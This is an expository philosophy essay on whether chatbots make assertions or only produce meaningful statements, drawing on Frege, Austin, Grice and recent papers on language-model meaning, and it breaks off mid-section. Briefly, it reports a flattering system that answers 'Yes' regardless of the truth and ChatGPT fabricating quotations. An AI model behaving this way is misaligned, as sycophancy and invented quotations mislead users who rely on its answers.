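# Can an AI system assert anything, or does it only produce statements?

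## What a statement is, and what assertion adds to it

To assert something is to put it forward as true, in one's own voice. A guide who tells a tourist "Madrid is the capital of Spain" asserts that Madrid is the capital of Spain. A guide who asks whether Madrid is the capital, or supposes for the sake of argument that it is, uses almost the same words without asserting it. Philosophers call asserting, asking and supposing *speech acts*, things people do with language. Many regard assertion as the central speech act, since people mostly pass on information by asserting it and are held responsible if they get it wrong.

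If you ask a chatbot for the capital of Spain, it may output "Madrid is the capital of Spain." The sentence is true, but philosophers disagree about whether anyone has asserted it. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, use the name "Thesis of Chatbot Assertion" for the view that chatbots can make assertions and that at least some of what current ones output is assertion. They think nobody should dismiss the thesis as naive, though they note that few theorists have endorsed it. The thesis could be false for more than one reason, and telling those reasons apart requires distinctions that long predate chatbots.

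### Sentences and propositions

The same sentence can say different things on different occasions, so the British philosopher P. F. Strawson, writing in the early 1950s, argued that sentences themselves are neither true nor false. In his best-known example, one man says "The king of France is wise" in the reign of Louis XIV and another says it in the reign of Louis XV. They use the same sentence to make two statements about two kings, and one statement may be true while the other is false. Similarly, "I am over six feet tall" makes a different statement when a different person says it. Different sentences can also make the same statement. Walter Scott wrote both *Waverley* and *Ivanhoe*, so "The author of *Waverley* is dead" and "The author of *Ivanhoe* is dead" say the same thing of the same man, and on Strawson's view they make one statement.

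Madrid is no exception. In 1603 the Spanish court sat in Valladolid, and anyone who said "Madrid is the capital of Spain" that year arguably said something false. Today "Madrid es la capital de España" says in other words exactly what the English sentence says. The thing that stays the same across the two languages, and that is true or false, is a *proposition*: what a declarative sentence says in its context. (Some philosophers would find two propositions in the *Waverley* and *Ivanhoe* sentences, because a reader could accept one and doubt the other. Little in the debate over chatbots depends on how finely one slices here.)

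A speaker can use a meaningful sentence without saying anything true or false. Bertrand Russell had analysed "The king of France is bald" as saying, among other things, that there is exactly one king of France. France now has no king, so on this analysis the sentence is false. Strawson thought this misdescribed how people talk. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peter Frederick Strawson* entry, he expected hearers to reply with something like "You must be under a misapprehension", not "That is false". Cohen (2008), in lecture notes on the dispute, adds that on Strawson's view the speaker has made no attribution, and so no false one.

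It remains hard to say what truth value, if any, such sentences have. Strawson's underlying distinction, between what a sentence means and what a person does by using it on an occasion, has lasted better. He held that people refer by using expressions, which do not refer on their own. If he was right, then when a machine produces a sentence about Madrid, it is not obvious who, if anyone, has used the word "Madrid" to refer to the city.

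### Content and force

A sentence can express a proposition without being used to assert it. The German logician Gottlob Frege introduced a symbol for this difference in 1879. In his notation, as set out in *Translations from the Philosophical Writings of Gottlob Frege* (Frege 1960), a horizontal stroke in front of a formula marks what follows as a content that somebody could judge to be true. A short vertical stroke at its left end marks that the writer does judge it to be true. With both strokes, the formula for "unlike magnetic poles attract one another" records a judgment. Without the vertical stroke, the writer only brings the idea of the attraction to the reader's mind, for example so that the reader can test whether it is correct by drawing inferences from it.

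Sentences with "if" show why Frege needed the separation. In his example, one can judge that if the Moon is in quadrature with the Sun, it appears semicircular, without knowing whether it is in quadrature tonight. Similarly, someone who says "If Madrid is the capital of Spain, the foreign embassies are there" asserts the whole conditional without asserting or denying its first clause. That clause must still express a proposition, because otherwise the conditional would not be about anything.

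An example in Frege's late essay on negation shows that assertion is something added to content. The example is this inference: if the accused was not in Berlin when the victim died, he is not the killer; he was not in Berlin then; so he is not the killer. The reasoning is valid only if the clause after "if" and the second premise have the same content. Whoever reasons this way asserts that content in the second premise but not in the first. If assertion were part of what the words mean, either the speaker would already have asserted the alibi in the "if" clause, or the words would change their meaning between the premises and the conclusion would not follow. Frege's immediate target was the idea that denying is a special way of judging, but the argument applies to assertion in general.

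Frege used the term assertoric *force* for what assertion adds to a statement, and philosophers now use "force" for whatever someone does with a content, such as asserting it, asking about it or supposing it. The American philosopher C. S. Peirce made much the same distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* entry quotes him as saying that people may affirm, deny, doubt, ask about or command the same proposition without making it a different proposition.

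Frege also remarked that language has no special word or syllable for assertion; we express it through the form of the declarative sentence. The words alone therefore don't show whether a sentence has assertoric force, and adding more words doesn't change this. "It is true that Madrid is the capital of Spain" can stand unasserted after an "if", and an actor can say "I hereby assert that Madrid is the capital of Spain" on stage without asserting anything. If the chatbot's sentence has assertoric force, something other than the text on the screen must give it that force.

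Chatbot users already sort output by something like force. Williams and Bayne point out that a false sentence counts as a "hallucination", a falsehood the system has presented as fact, when it answers a factual question but not when it appears in a short story the user asked for. They treat this as one reason to take seriously the idea that chatbots assert things. The reason is modest, because the sorting might reflect a difference in the system or only in how readers take the text.

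### Austin's levels of speech act

Frege was interested in logic and said little about speaking as a kind of action, which the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin made his subject. In *How To Do Things with Words*, Austin divides "saying something" into three acts, each building on the one before. A speaker makes certain noises (a *phonetic* act). In making them, the speaker utters words, as belonging to a vocabulary and as conforming to a grammar (a *phatic* act). The speaker also generally uses those words with a more or less definite sense and reference (a *rhetic* act). Together these make up a *locutionary* act, which is saying something in the full normal sense.

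It is possible to perform a lower-level act without performing the ones above it. On Austin's account, a monkey that makes a noise indistinguishable from "go" performs no phatic act, because it does not utter the noise as a word. Someone who reads out a Latin sentence without knowing what it means utters words and so performs a phatic act, but not a rhetic one. Austin's test for the difference is grammatical. We report a phatic act with quotation marks, as in he said "The cat is on the mat", and a rhetic act with a "that" clause, as in he said that the cat was on the mat.

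The same test applies to chatbots. Nobody disputes that the chatbot output the words "Madrid is the capital of Spain", but sceptics object to the report that it *said that* Madrid is the capital of Spain. They think the chatbot is like the reader of Latin, or perhaps the monkey. The comparison with the monkey is strained, because the monkey produces an English word by luck, whereas training on a vast amount of written language has shaped the chatbot's output to fit English vocabulary and grammar.

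Austin placed the *illocutionary* act above the locutionary act. A speaker performs it *in* saying something, as when she informs, warns, orders or asks, and force belongs to this act. His example is the sentence "It is going to charge". A hearer may know exactly what it means and which animal it concerns, and still not know whether the speaker is warning anyone. The *perlocutionary* act is the effect a speaker brings about *by* saying something. The guide informs the tourist in saying that Madrid is the capital, and she may also convince or bore him by saying it. A chatbot's output plainly has effects of this last sort on its readers, but a thunderstorm can affect people in this way too, so effects on an audience are poor evidence that anyone has performed an illocutionary act.

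Austin held that to perform a locutionary act is in general also to perform an illocutionary one, though he set aside acting, fiction, poetry, quotation and recitation as special uses of speech. Anyone who accepts this and grants that a chatbot says things in the full sense will find it hard to deny that the chatbot also performs illocutionary acts in saying them. A philosopher who wants to hold that machine output has content but no force can avoid this conclusion by locating the content in the words themselves rather than in any act of the machine's.

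### Two meanings of "statement"

The word "statement" is used in two ways. For Strawson, a statement is the thing that is true or false. Austin often uses the word for something a speaker does, as when he asks whether "It is going to charge" is a statement or a warning. Williams and Bayne likewise give "stating" as a near synonym of "asserting", and many authors write the same way. Everyday English allows both uses, since "the minister's statement" can mean what she said or her saying it.

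From here on, "statement" means a declarative output that expresses a proposition, whether or not anyone puts that proposition forward as true. To assert a proposition is also to put it forward as true. If stating and asserting were the same thing, "the chatbot makes statements but asserts nothing" would be a contradiction, and our choice of words would rule out a substantive position.

That phrase explains less than it seems to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses several problems with the similar formula that an asserter "presents a proposition as true". A guess or a conjecture also presents its content as true, in a way. So does an obsolete label on a bottle, which still represents the contents as vinegar after somebody has filled the bottle with oil. A stronger sense of "present" excludes the label, but in that sense presenting seems to already mean asserting, which makes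 the definition circular. The words "in one's own voice" help to exclude actors and people who quote others, but they do not explain what vouching for a proposition consists in, and rival theories of assertion differ on that. For now, the formula only identifies what needs to be explained. The label does show, though, that words can represent something as true when nobody is vouching for it.

### Sentences that nobody asserts

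People often make statements without asserting them. Williams and Bayne imagine someone who tests a microphone by saying a true sentence about the capital of Chad. Similarly, a sound engineer might test one by saying "Madrid is the capital of Spain". She understands the sentence, believes it and chose to say it, but she has not asserted anything. If she had said "Barcelona is the capital of Spain" instead, nobody could accuse her of lying or even of making a mistake. Austin might deny that she performed a rhetic act at all, since he mentions people who merely "mumble over some sentence" as a case of words without use. We don't need to settle that to call her sentence a statement in the thinner sense, because it expresses a proposition even though she has not put that proposition forward.

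A pupil who reads the same line aloud from a geography worksheet may understand every word or may just be sounding them out, but either way the words are somebody else's. A listener who hears only the reading cannot tell whether the worksheet's author was asserting the line or had included it in a true-or-false exercise where half the lines are wrong.

Williams and Bayne suppose that ants trace the sentence in sand by chance. The ants do not understand it and are not even trying to produce speech, so it is doubtful that they produce even a statement. Some readers will say that the marks are an English sentence and mean what that sentence means, while others will say that they are grooves that happen to look like one.

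These cases suggest different conclusions about chatbots. The engineer has everything an asserter needs but isn't asserting at the moment, so if a chatbot resembles the engineer, it can assert, and the only question is when it does. The ants have nothing an asserter needs, so if a chatbot resembles them, making its output more accurate will not turn that output into assertion. A chatbot does differ from the ants in one respect that everyone should concede. The ants' sentence is true by coincidence, so it gives a passer-by no reason to believe it, whereas a good chatbot outputs "Madrid" rather than "Barcelona" for reasons connected with the fact that Madrid is the capital. The dispute is over whether such a connection is enough for meaning, and if so, whether it also helps make the output an assertion.

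### Being about something, and intending something

Philosophers discuss the ants' problem under the heading of *intentionality*, the property of being about something. A belief that Madrid is hot in August has it, and so do a hope, a sentence and a street map. Intentionality is easily confused with *intending*, which is aiming to do something. An intention to visit Madrid has intentionality because it is about Madrid, but someone can hold the belief about August without intending anything. People arguing about machines misunderstand each other when one side denies that a chatbot intends to speak and the other hears a denial that its words are about anything.

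The American philosopher John Searle also distinguished between *derived* and *original* intentionality, or aboutness (he more often called the second kind "intrinsic"). A map of Madrid has derived intentionality because it is about the city only through the minds that made it or read it that way. A traveller's thought about Madrid has original intentionality because it is about the city without anyone having to interpret it. Derived intentionality is enough for truth and error, since a map can be accurate or inaccurate. So a machine with no thoughts of its own might still output true sentences about Madrid, provided that their intentionality can come from somewhere else.

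Where it would come from is less clear than with a map. In *Meaning*, Grice (1957) was inclined to say that a traffic light's change to red meant that the traffic was to stop, but he found it very unnatural to say that somebody, such as the town corporation, meant this by that particular change. Yet there still seemed to him to be "some sort of reference to somebody's intentions". We can at least find the people who decided what a red light would stand for. No one decided that a chatbot would output this sentence about Madrid to this user, though generations of English speakers did settle what its words stand for.

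### Grice's analysis of speaker meaning

Grice's main aim was to say what it is for a person to mean something, and the traffic light is a side issue in his paper. He first set aside a different use of "mean". "Those spots mean measles" cannot be true of a patient who has no measles, and nobody means anything *by* the spots. By contrast, three rings on a bus bell mean that the bus is full, even if the conductor has miscounted. Grice called the second sort *nonnatural* meaning, and he developed his account of it by trying conditions and finding cases that met them but were not cases of this kind of meaning.

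On Grice's account, a speaker who means something intends to produce a belief, intends the audience to recognize that intention, and intends this recognition to help produce the belief. The first intention is not enough. A man who leaves B's handkerchief near the scene of a murder so that the detective will suspect B does not mean by it that B is the murderer, because his plan requires that the detective miss his intention. The first two together are not enough either. When Herod has the head of John the Baptist brought to Salome on a charger, he wants her to believe that John is dead and to see that he wants this, but he has not *told* her that John is dead, since the head would convince her whatever his intentions were. The third intention explains the difference between showing Mr X a photograph of his wife with Mr Y and drawing the scene for him. The photograph would convince him whatever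 I intended, while the drawing convinces him only if he takes me to be informing him and not doodling.

Applied to the guide and the tourist, the finished analysis has three clauses. By "Madrid is the capital of Spain" the guide means that Madrid is the capital of Spain if she utters it intending

1. that the tourist come to believe that Madrid is the capital of Spain;
2. that he recognise that she intends this;
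3. that his recognising it be part of why he comes to believe it.

The third clause requires the recognition to give the audience a reason, not merely cause the effect. Grice imagines a man who blushes whenever he recognises that a certain grunt is intended to make him blush. Grice denies that the grunt means anything, because the man cannot control his blushing.

An intention of this sort is a *communicative intention*, and it may seem to require complicated thinking, even from people. Grice anticipated this objection and denied that he wanted to fill our talking life with "armies of complicated psychological occurrences". Speakers rarely formulate such intentions to themselves. Observers ascribe them from context and general usage, much as they ascribe to a man with a cigarette in his mouth the intention to find his matches. This makes the analysis easier for humans to satisfy. A defender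 of chatbots who hopes it does the same for machines still needs a reason to think that machines have intentions, because Grice's method is for ascribing intentions to creatures that have them.

Grice's subject was meaning. Later philosophers turned his clauses into conditions on assertion, a step that others resist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* entry distinguishes what a sentence means in general from what a speaker means by it on an occasion. Grice's work left a question about which of these explains the other, and many readers take him to explain sentence meaning through speakers' intentions. If sentence meaning does depend on speakers' intentions, one might argue that words mean nothing when nobody intends anything by them.

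### How a chatbot produces the sentence

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for each possible next *token*, a word or piece of a word. A program picks a token, adds it to the text, and runs the network again, until the answer is complete. Developers first train the network to predict what comes next in a huge body of text. This produces a *base model*. Given "Madrid is the capital of", a base model makes "Spain" very probable, because such text usually continues that way. Given the start of a list of common geographical errors, it may just as readily supply an error. Developers then apply *fine-tuning*, further training on sample conversations and people's ratings of answers, which makes correct and helpful replies more likely. Williams and Bayne adopt a suggestion from the philosophers Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn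 that a base model's sentences may have only the function of being statistically probable, while suitable fine-tuning may give a model the function of outputting sentences that are true or informative.

This description doesn't mention a proposition, an intention or a hearer. That proves little, since a description of the guide's neurons wouldn't mention them either. But it does mean that someone who sees "Madrid is the capital of Spain" on the screen has three questions to ask. Does the output have content, so that it is a statement and doesn't just look like one? Does the system mean it, in Grice's sense or a less demanding one? Does anyone, whether the system or a person or company behind it, put it forward as true?

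## The argument that machine output has no meaning because nobody intends it

The most sweeping reason to deny that chatbots assert anything is that their output has no content to assert. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, defend this view. They accept that chatbots are fluent and useful, but they hold that when one outputs "Madrid is the capital of Spain", the string of characters is neither true nor false. It would then not even be a statement, let alone an assertion. Their argument is short:

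1. A sentence used on a particular occasion has a literal meaning only if whoever produced it has suitable intentions, along with some beliefs about what the words mean.
2. Large language models have no such intentions or beliefs.
3. So the output of large language models has no literal meaning.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who thinks the chatbot's sentence is true has to reject one of them. Grice used a speaker's intentions to explain what the speaker means. This argument relies on the stronger claim that those intentions also settle what the speaker's words literally mean.

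### Bats, boots and red glasses

To support the claim about intentions, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a speaker, Sita, who says "A bat is stuck in the window." Since "bat" can mean a flying mammal or a piece of sports equipment, the sentence can express two propositions, and one may be true while the other is false. They think the proposition Sita expressed depends on which one she intended. The same goes for "Frank hit the boy with the briefcase," where the briefcase may be Frank's weapon or the boy's luggage, even though no single word is ambiguous.

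One could reply that the situation settles the matter, not the speaker. They offer a variant to block this. Sita glimpses something in the window, takes it for the animal and says her sentence. In fact it is a piece of sports equipment, and everyone else can see that, so they naturally take her to be talking about it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said is false. If so, her intention has fixed the meaning against the only interpretation her hearers could reasonably adopt. (The judgment is open to dispute. Someone might think that Sita said something true by accident while believing something false.)

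They allow an exception. Suppose Sita overhears the sentence without knowing which kind of bat the speaker had in mind, and later reports, "Someone said that a bat is stuck in the window." Her words take their meaning from the original speaker, and she may not know what she has reported. They think people rarely use ambiguous words this way, but a defender of chatbots might say that chatbots almost always do.

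Other words depend on context without being ambiguous. Sita babysits Malik, a five-year-old who is 130 cm tall. The average for his age is between 102 and 109 cm. If she says "Malik is quite tall", this is true only because she is comparing him with other five-year-olds, not people in general. On their view, her intention supplies the comparison, and a machine without intentions supplies none. They make an exception for output that relies on the user's prompt, but this exception may be larger than they suggest. Chatbots mostly respond to prompts, and a user who asks whether Malik is tall for his age has already supplied the comparison.

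Pronouns are a harder case, as in "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." Most readers will take Maya to be wearing her own glasses. If they learn that Sita needs her red glasses to see far, they will readily take Sita to be wearing them, and other background information could lead them to think Maya is wearing Sita's. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that if the producer of these sentences had nobody in mind, there is no fact about who was wearing whose glasses. Even *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), which defends the idea that machine output is meaningful, allows that communicative intentions might play some necessary role, and notes that much of the recent debate about them concerns context-sensitive words such as demonstratives.

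In the last example, Sita says "There is something in the boot." In Canada a boot is footwear, while in Britain it may also be the luggage space of a car, so her intention determines which variety of English she is speaking. But she can't mean whatever she likes. Among Canadians in Toronto, she can't use the sentence to assert that something is in the car's luggage space, because she has no reason to expect them to understand it that way.

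In all these examples, intention determines which of the readings allowed by the conventions of English is meant. But "Madrid is the capital of Spain" has only one sensible reading, even though there is a Madrid in Iowa and "capital" can also mean money or a large letter. The argument therefore needs another step to show that this sentence is also meaningless when a machine outputs it.

### From ambiguous words to all words

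Hattiangadi and Schoubye foresee this objection. They reply that marks and sounds mean nothing by themselves. Conventions give words their meanings, and those conventions are arbitrary and change over time. "Madrid" could have been the word for a kind of fish, and "awful" and "bully" have changed their meanings. In some of the infinitely many possible languages, the string "Madrid is the capital of Spain" means something quite different. Communicating in a shared language works only if speaker and audience settle on the same interpretation, so something has to determine which conventions apply when somebody produces the string. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that the producer's intention does this. Every sentence is then like "There is something in the boot", because even if it has only one reading in English, something must determine that it is in English.

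This step seems to me the most vulnerable part of their case for requiring intentions. Something must plausibly connect the string with English rather than with some other possible language, but it doesn't follow that the connection has to be an intention of whoever, or whatever, produced the string this time. The history of the words could provide it instead, since the model's training text consists largely of sentences that people used with their ordinary meanings. Those who require intentions answer that a speaker who borrows a word's meaning from a language community must intend to do so, but defenders of machine meaning dispute this.

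### Intentions without explicit thought

Hattiangadi and Schoubye, like Grice, don't want to credit speakers with elaborate thoughts. A small child can use words well without having the concept of meaning, so they require only *implicit* attitudes. An explicit attitude is a thought made up of concepts, and it can be put into words. An implicit attitude shows in a person's behaviour, though the person may be unable to put it into words.

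In their example, Sita has two concepts that correspond to the word "bat", one of the animal and one of the sports equipment. On their account, her implicit beliefs about what words mean consist in such correspondences between her concepts and English expressions, and her implicit intention consists in what her concepts cause her to say. If her belief that a bat is stuck in the window contains the animal concept and leads her to say so, then she intends to communicate that an animal is stuck there. She does not also need to think about her audience or about English.

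This answers the worry about children, but it also makes it easier for machines to qualify. Hattiangadi and Schoubye write that implicit intentions amount to "connections from internal representations to output behaviour". Whether a language model has implicit intentions is then partly an empirical question. We would want to know whether the model has internal states that correspond to the different meanings of a word, and whether those states help to cause its output. Hattiangadi and Schoubye offer several reasons for thinking that it does not.

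### Whether "bat" has only one vector

A language model represents each token as a *vector*, a long list of numbers. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that the word "bat" gets the same vector whether it refers to a mammal or to sports equipment. So even if that vector caused the model to output "bat", it could not determine which meaning the word had. They make the same argument about whole sentences, which they say get one encoding regardless of context.

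This is true of the vectors that enter the network, but not of the ones the network computes from them. Current chatbots run on *transformers*, networks that pass the vectors through a stack of layers. At each layer, a mechanism called attention adds information from other tokens in the text to each token's vector. After a few layers, the vector for "bat" in a text about caves therefore differs from the vector for "bat" in a text about baseball. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, describe how training produces such a difference for the word "racket". The model has to predict words such as "tennis" and "serve" near some occurrences of "racket", and words such as "din" and "banging" near others. Training gradually pushes the vectors for the two groups apart because that improves the predictions.

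Hattiangadi and Schoubye cite Lake and Murphy (2020) for the claim about "bat", but *Word meaning in minds and machines* does not support it in this general form. Lake and Murphy say that a word with several meanings has a single *input* vector, and then test whether context changes the later ones. They took the final-layer vector for "bank" in three sentences from BERT, an early transformer that fills in missing words, and compared it with the vectors for four other words, each placed in the frame "She sees the ...". They used cosine similarity, **a**·**b** / (|**a**||**b**|) for vectors **a** and **b**, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

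| Word compared with "bank" | "She sees the bank." | "She swims toward the bank." | "She deposits it at the bank." |
|---|---|---|---|
| treasury | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| ATM | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| shore | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| beach | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

In a sentence about swimming, the vector for "bank" moves towards "shore", and in one about depositing it stays close to "ATM". GPT-2, an early text-generating model from OpenAI, gave similar results for "bank" but failed with "lead". Even in "She lifted the lead", the word's vector stayed closer to "advantage" than to the metal. Lake and Murphy also point out that the test is fairly easy. A vector can pass by moving towards the right meaning, even if it contains little of what people know about lead, such as that it is heavy and poisonous.

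Later work supports the same conclusion. *Analysis and Evaluation of Language Models for Word Sense Disambiguation* (2020) reports that BERT's contextual vectors for an ambiguous word generally form clear clusters by sense when plotted. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) used *probes*, small classifiers trained to detect a concept from a model's vectors. The probes did little better than guessing from the input vector of a passage's last token, but much better from the same token's vector at later layers, so the network must have added information from the rest of the passage. But a probe for ambition reached 87% accuracy on the plain average of all the input vectors, so some of what these probes detect may be little more than which words occur in the passage.

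An implicit intention requires that the differences between a word's vectors for different meanings affect the output. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, tested this in three text-generating models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. They used pairs of sentences such as "The steep bank holds the water" and "The local bank holds my money". The two vectors for the ambiguous word moved furthest apart in the middle layers and then partly converged, while the models' predictions of the next word kept diverging. The researchers then replaced the word's vector in one sentence with its vector from the other. When the two meanings were unrelated and the swap was made in the late layers, about 95% of the model's top ten predictions matched the sentence that the vector came from. In the early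 layers the figure was between 23% and 34%.

The middle-layer figures, between 66% and 79%, are better evidence than the late-layer figure, because by the late layers the network has little left to do before it makes its prediction. But a swapped vector carries information about all the preceding words, not only about which meaning "bank" has. Scott and colleagues also kept only pairs for which a model's predictions already differed clearly. "Bat" was a candidate, but its sentences did not pass the checks in any of the three models.

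Two further limits matter for the argument about intention. Every test sentence contained words that made the meaning clear, so the experiments didn't test an ambiguous sentence such as "A bat is stuck in the window." They also covered only vectors that the network computes after the ambiguous word is in the text, whereas Sita's intention comes before she says "bat" and explains why she says it. To find a counterpart in a chatbot, one would have to look at the state that leads it to output the word.

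The evidence therefore refutes the claim that nothing in the model distinguishes the two kinds of bat, at least if "bat" behaves like the words researchers have tested. The model has an internal difference that corresponds to the difference in meaning and affects the text that follows, which is something like one ingredient of an implicit intention. The evidence doesn't yet show that the model intends to say one thing rather than another.

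### Tokens, chance and prediction

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that tokenisation, which divides text into tokens before a model processes it, destroys even the information about which units are meaningful. The program that does this builds its vocabulary from character sequences that occur often, not from units that mean something. A vocabulary built from English text is likely to include "ea" but not "aa", and "Jackson" might become "Ja", "ck" and "son".

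But people also have to find the words in what they hear. Stone and Stojnić point out that "I want a racket" and "I want to rack it" can sound the same, so a hearer must work out where the words begin and end. They argue that what matters is whether the system goes on to organise its input into words, and they cite evidence that human learners and computer models use similar statistical clues to do this. Tokenisation makes the task harder for the model, but we can't conclude that the model never recovers meaningful units just because its input isn't divided into them.

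Another worry is that the same kind of network can process images, brain scans or proteins. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that a transformer has no way of knowing whether its vectors encode language or "the brain activity of a fish". That seems right for an untrained network. But once a network has been trained on English, its internal connections reflect English, and we can infer little about what it has learned from the fact that the same design could have served another purpose.

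Hattiangadi and Schoubye put more weight on chance. A setting called temperature controls how often the program picks a token other than the most probable one. Sita may also choose freely between ways of answering a question, but all her options express the same proposition. A model's options need not, and since each token it picks affects the later ones, it may give contradictory answers to the same question on different occasions. This difference is real, but it is not clear that it concerns meaning. At temperature zero, the program always picks the most probable token, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye would still call its output meaningless. If a guide tossed a coin to decide between saying "Madrid is the capital of Spain" and "Barcelona is the capital of Spain", she would be a bad guide, but tourists would still understand her. Inconsistent answers are better evidence that the model has no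 settled belief to express than that its output has no meaning.

The point about training is the most serious of these. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, developers train models from start to finish to predict tokens. If a model has any implicit beliefs, they concern which tokens tend to occur together, and if it has an implicit intention, it is to predict the next token. They contrast this with a person, Sita, giving directions from the Jackson Heights neighbourhood to New York University. She understands the names, remembers which train goes there, and says so because she wants to answer. The model, they say, has no memories of Jackson Heights to consult, only information about sequences of tokens.

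This argument is too quick to infer what training produces from what it rewards. Natural selection favoured ancestors who had more offspring, but it doesn't follow that Sita intends to reproduce when she gives directions. A network might get better at predicting text about trains by coming to represent which train goes where, and we can't know from the training goal alone whether it has.

Stone and Stojnić argue that fine-tuning does not bring a chatbot close enough to having an aim in speaking. Developers build a *reward model* that scores replies by how much human raters would like them, and then adjust the chatbot to output replies with high scores. The reward attaches to pieces of text and need not favour any particular proposition. It can favour the word "yes", for example, whatever that word conveys. Stone and Stojnić imagine a user who asks which of two claims is right and adds that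 he believes the first. A flattering system begins its reply with "Yes" whichever claim is right, and then names the right one.

Stone and Stojnić find strong reasons to deny that chatbots have communicative intentions, although they think the output is meaningful anyway. Part of their case concerns the kind of intention Grice described, in which a speaker intends to change the hearer's mind by getting the hearer to recognise that intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye require much less than that for literal meaning, so a chatbot could lack Grice's kind of intention and still meet their requirement.

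### Learning from text alone

Suppose that a model does separate the two meanings of "bat". What makes one group of vectors about mammals and the other about sports equipment? Hattiangadi and Schoubye note that any set of vectors has many possible interpretations. Patterns of activity in Sita's brain could also be interpreted in many ways, but she has seen bats, and that may help explain why some of those patterns are about bats.

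Five years earlier, Bender and Koller (2020) had argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) that a system trained only on form has no way to learn meaning. "Form" here means the marks or sounds of a language, not what people use them to convey. A person who knew no Hungarian and was locked in a library of Hungarian books without pictures might eventually learn which words follow which and even write convincing pages. But it is hard to see how she would discover which word means "bat". She could at least compare the books with her life outside the library, whereas a model trained only on text has no such experience to draw on. As Hattiangadi and Schoubye present Bender and Koller's argument, a model cannot intend to refer to bats because it has no independent causal contact with them. They regard their own argument as separate, because a speaker can refer to Aristotle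 without having met him, yet still needs an intention to settle which meaning an ambiguous word has.

Developers now train many chatbots on images as well as text, so the premise that the system has seen only form is no longer true of them. Lake and Murphy had argued that word meanings must be grounded in perception and action, and they thought models with links to vision and action were more promising than models trained on text alone. In a model trained on pictures with captions, one use of "bat" would go with pictures of small winged animals and the other with pictures of wooden clubs, which gives a better reason to say that the two internal states are about different things. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that pictures also reach the network as vectors, with no label identifying what they show, but the signals from Sita's eyes carry no label either.

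Tool use makes only a limited difference. A chatbot that searches the web before answering mostly gets more text. Stone and Stojnić argue that such additions constrain what the system outputs without making it any better at recognising what the user needs to know, and that the same reward model still guides its choice of words. A system that books a train to Madrid differs because the booking succeeds only if the ticket is for the right city, so its use of "Madrid" has consequences outside the text. But both pictures and actions bear mainly on whether the system's states are about anything, and a camera and a booking account would not by themselves give it the intention to tell anyone anything.

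### Ersatz meaning

Anyone who holds that machine output is meaningless needs to explain why it seems meaningful and why people learn things from it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that readers supply the meaning themselves. Suppose Sita sees an ant's trail in the sand that happens to resemble the sentence "A bat is stuck in the window." She will automatically read it as English, and will take "bat" to mean the animal or the piece of sports equipment, depending on which concept comes to mind. In effect, she pretends that a competent English speaker wrote it. If pressed, she will agree that the trail itself means nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye use the term *ersatz meaning* for meaning that a reader attributes through such a pretence.

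The pretence can be worthwhile. Suppose a user asks whether any mammals can fly, and the chatbot outputs, "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly." On this view, there is no fact about what "bat" means in the reply. But the reply is relevant only if "bat" refers to the animal, and it would be obviously false if the word referred to sports equipment. So the user reads it as the animal and learns something true. The user can't misunderstand the reply, because nobody meant anything by it.

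Stone and Stojnić object that the ersatz account makes it awkward to criticise chatbots. They discuss a 2025 exchange in which ChatGPT output quotations, supposedly from an essay by the writer Amanda Guinzburg, that did not appear in the essay. It seems natural to say that the output was false, but on the ersatz account one can say only that readers will tend to interpret it in a way that would make it false. This description is cumbersome but may still be correct.

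They also worry that the account would make some human messages meaningless. A doctor means to text her child but accidentally sends "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to a nurse, who gives a patient a test at four. They say it would be bizarre to tell the nurse that the message only seemed to mean something. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye can probably handle this case, because the doctor intended her words to have their English meanings and only sent them to the wrong person.

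Those who say that readers only pretend machine output has meaning have a harder time explaining why the pretence works so well. A sentence spelled by an ant's trail can be true only by luck, unlike a good chatbot's answer. The reader pretends in the same way in both cases, so the pretence can't explain the difference. A user who read the chatbot's output as some other possible language would get nonsense, so something in how the output is produced must make English the right language to read it in.

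## How machine output could have content without a speaker's intention

If a chatbot has no intentions, something else has to connect the string "Madrid is the capital of Spain" with English, and the word "Madrid" with a city. Philosophers have looked for that connection in the word's history, the purposes of the system's builders, the function that training gives the system's internal states, and the conventions of English. These proposals are not mutually exclusive, and some depend on one another.

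### The history of the word

An old and attractive view holds that a name refers to whatever best fits the information a speaker associates with it. A guide who says "Madrid" refers to Madrid because she knows many things that are true only of that city. If this view is right, a chatbot would need knowledge before its words could refer to anything.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that even when a person uses a name, it need not refer to whoever fits that person's information. They imagine Luke, who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which says that he proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. In fact, Gödel proved this. Luke texts a friend, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." His message is false because "Peano" refers to Peano. If the name referred to whoever fits Luke's information, he would have said something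 true about Gödel. In the same way, someone who has heard only that Madrid is the capital of Portugal is wrong about Madrid, not right about Lisbon.

Cases like this support *semantic externalism*, the view that what words refer to depends on causal and social history outside the user's head. The philosopher Saul Kripke pictured the history of a name as a chain. Somebody names a thing, and other people pass the name on to people who may know almost nothing about its bearer. Hilary Putnam made a similar point about ordinary nouns. He imagined a planet where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knew chemistry, people there and on Earth could have had the same beliefs about what they called "water" while referring to different substances. Putnam also thought that many of us can't tell an elm from a beech but still refer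 to beeches when we say "beech", because we defer to people who can.

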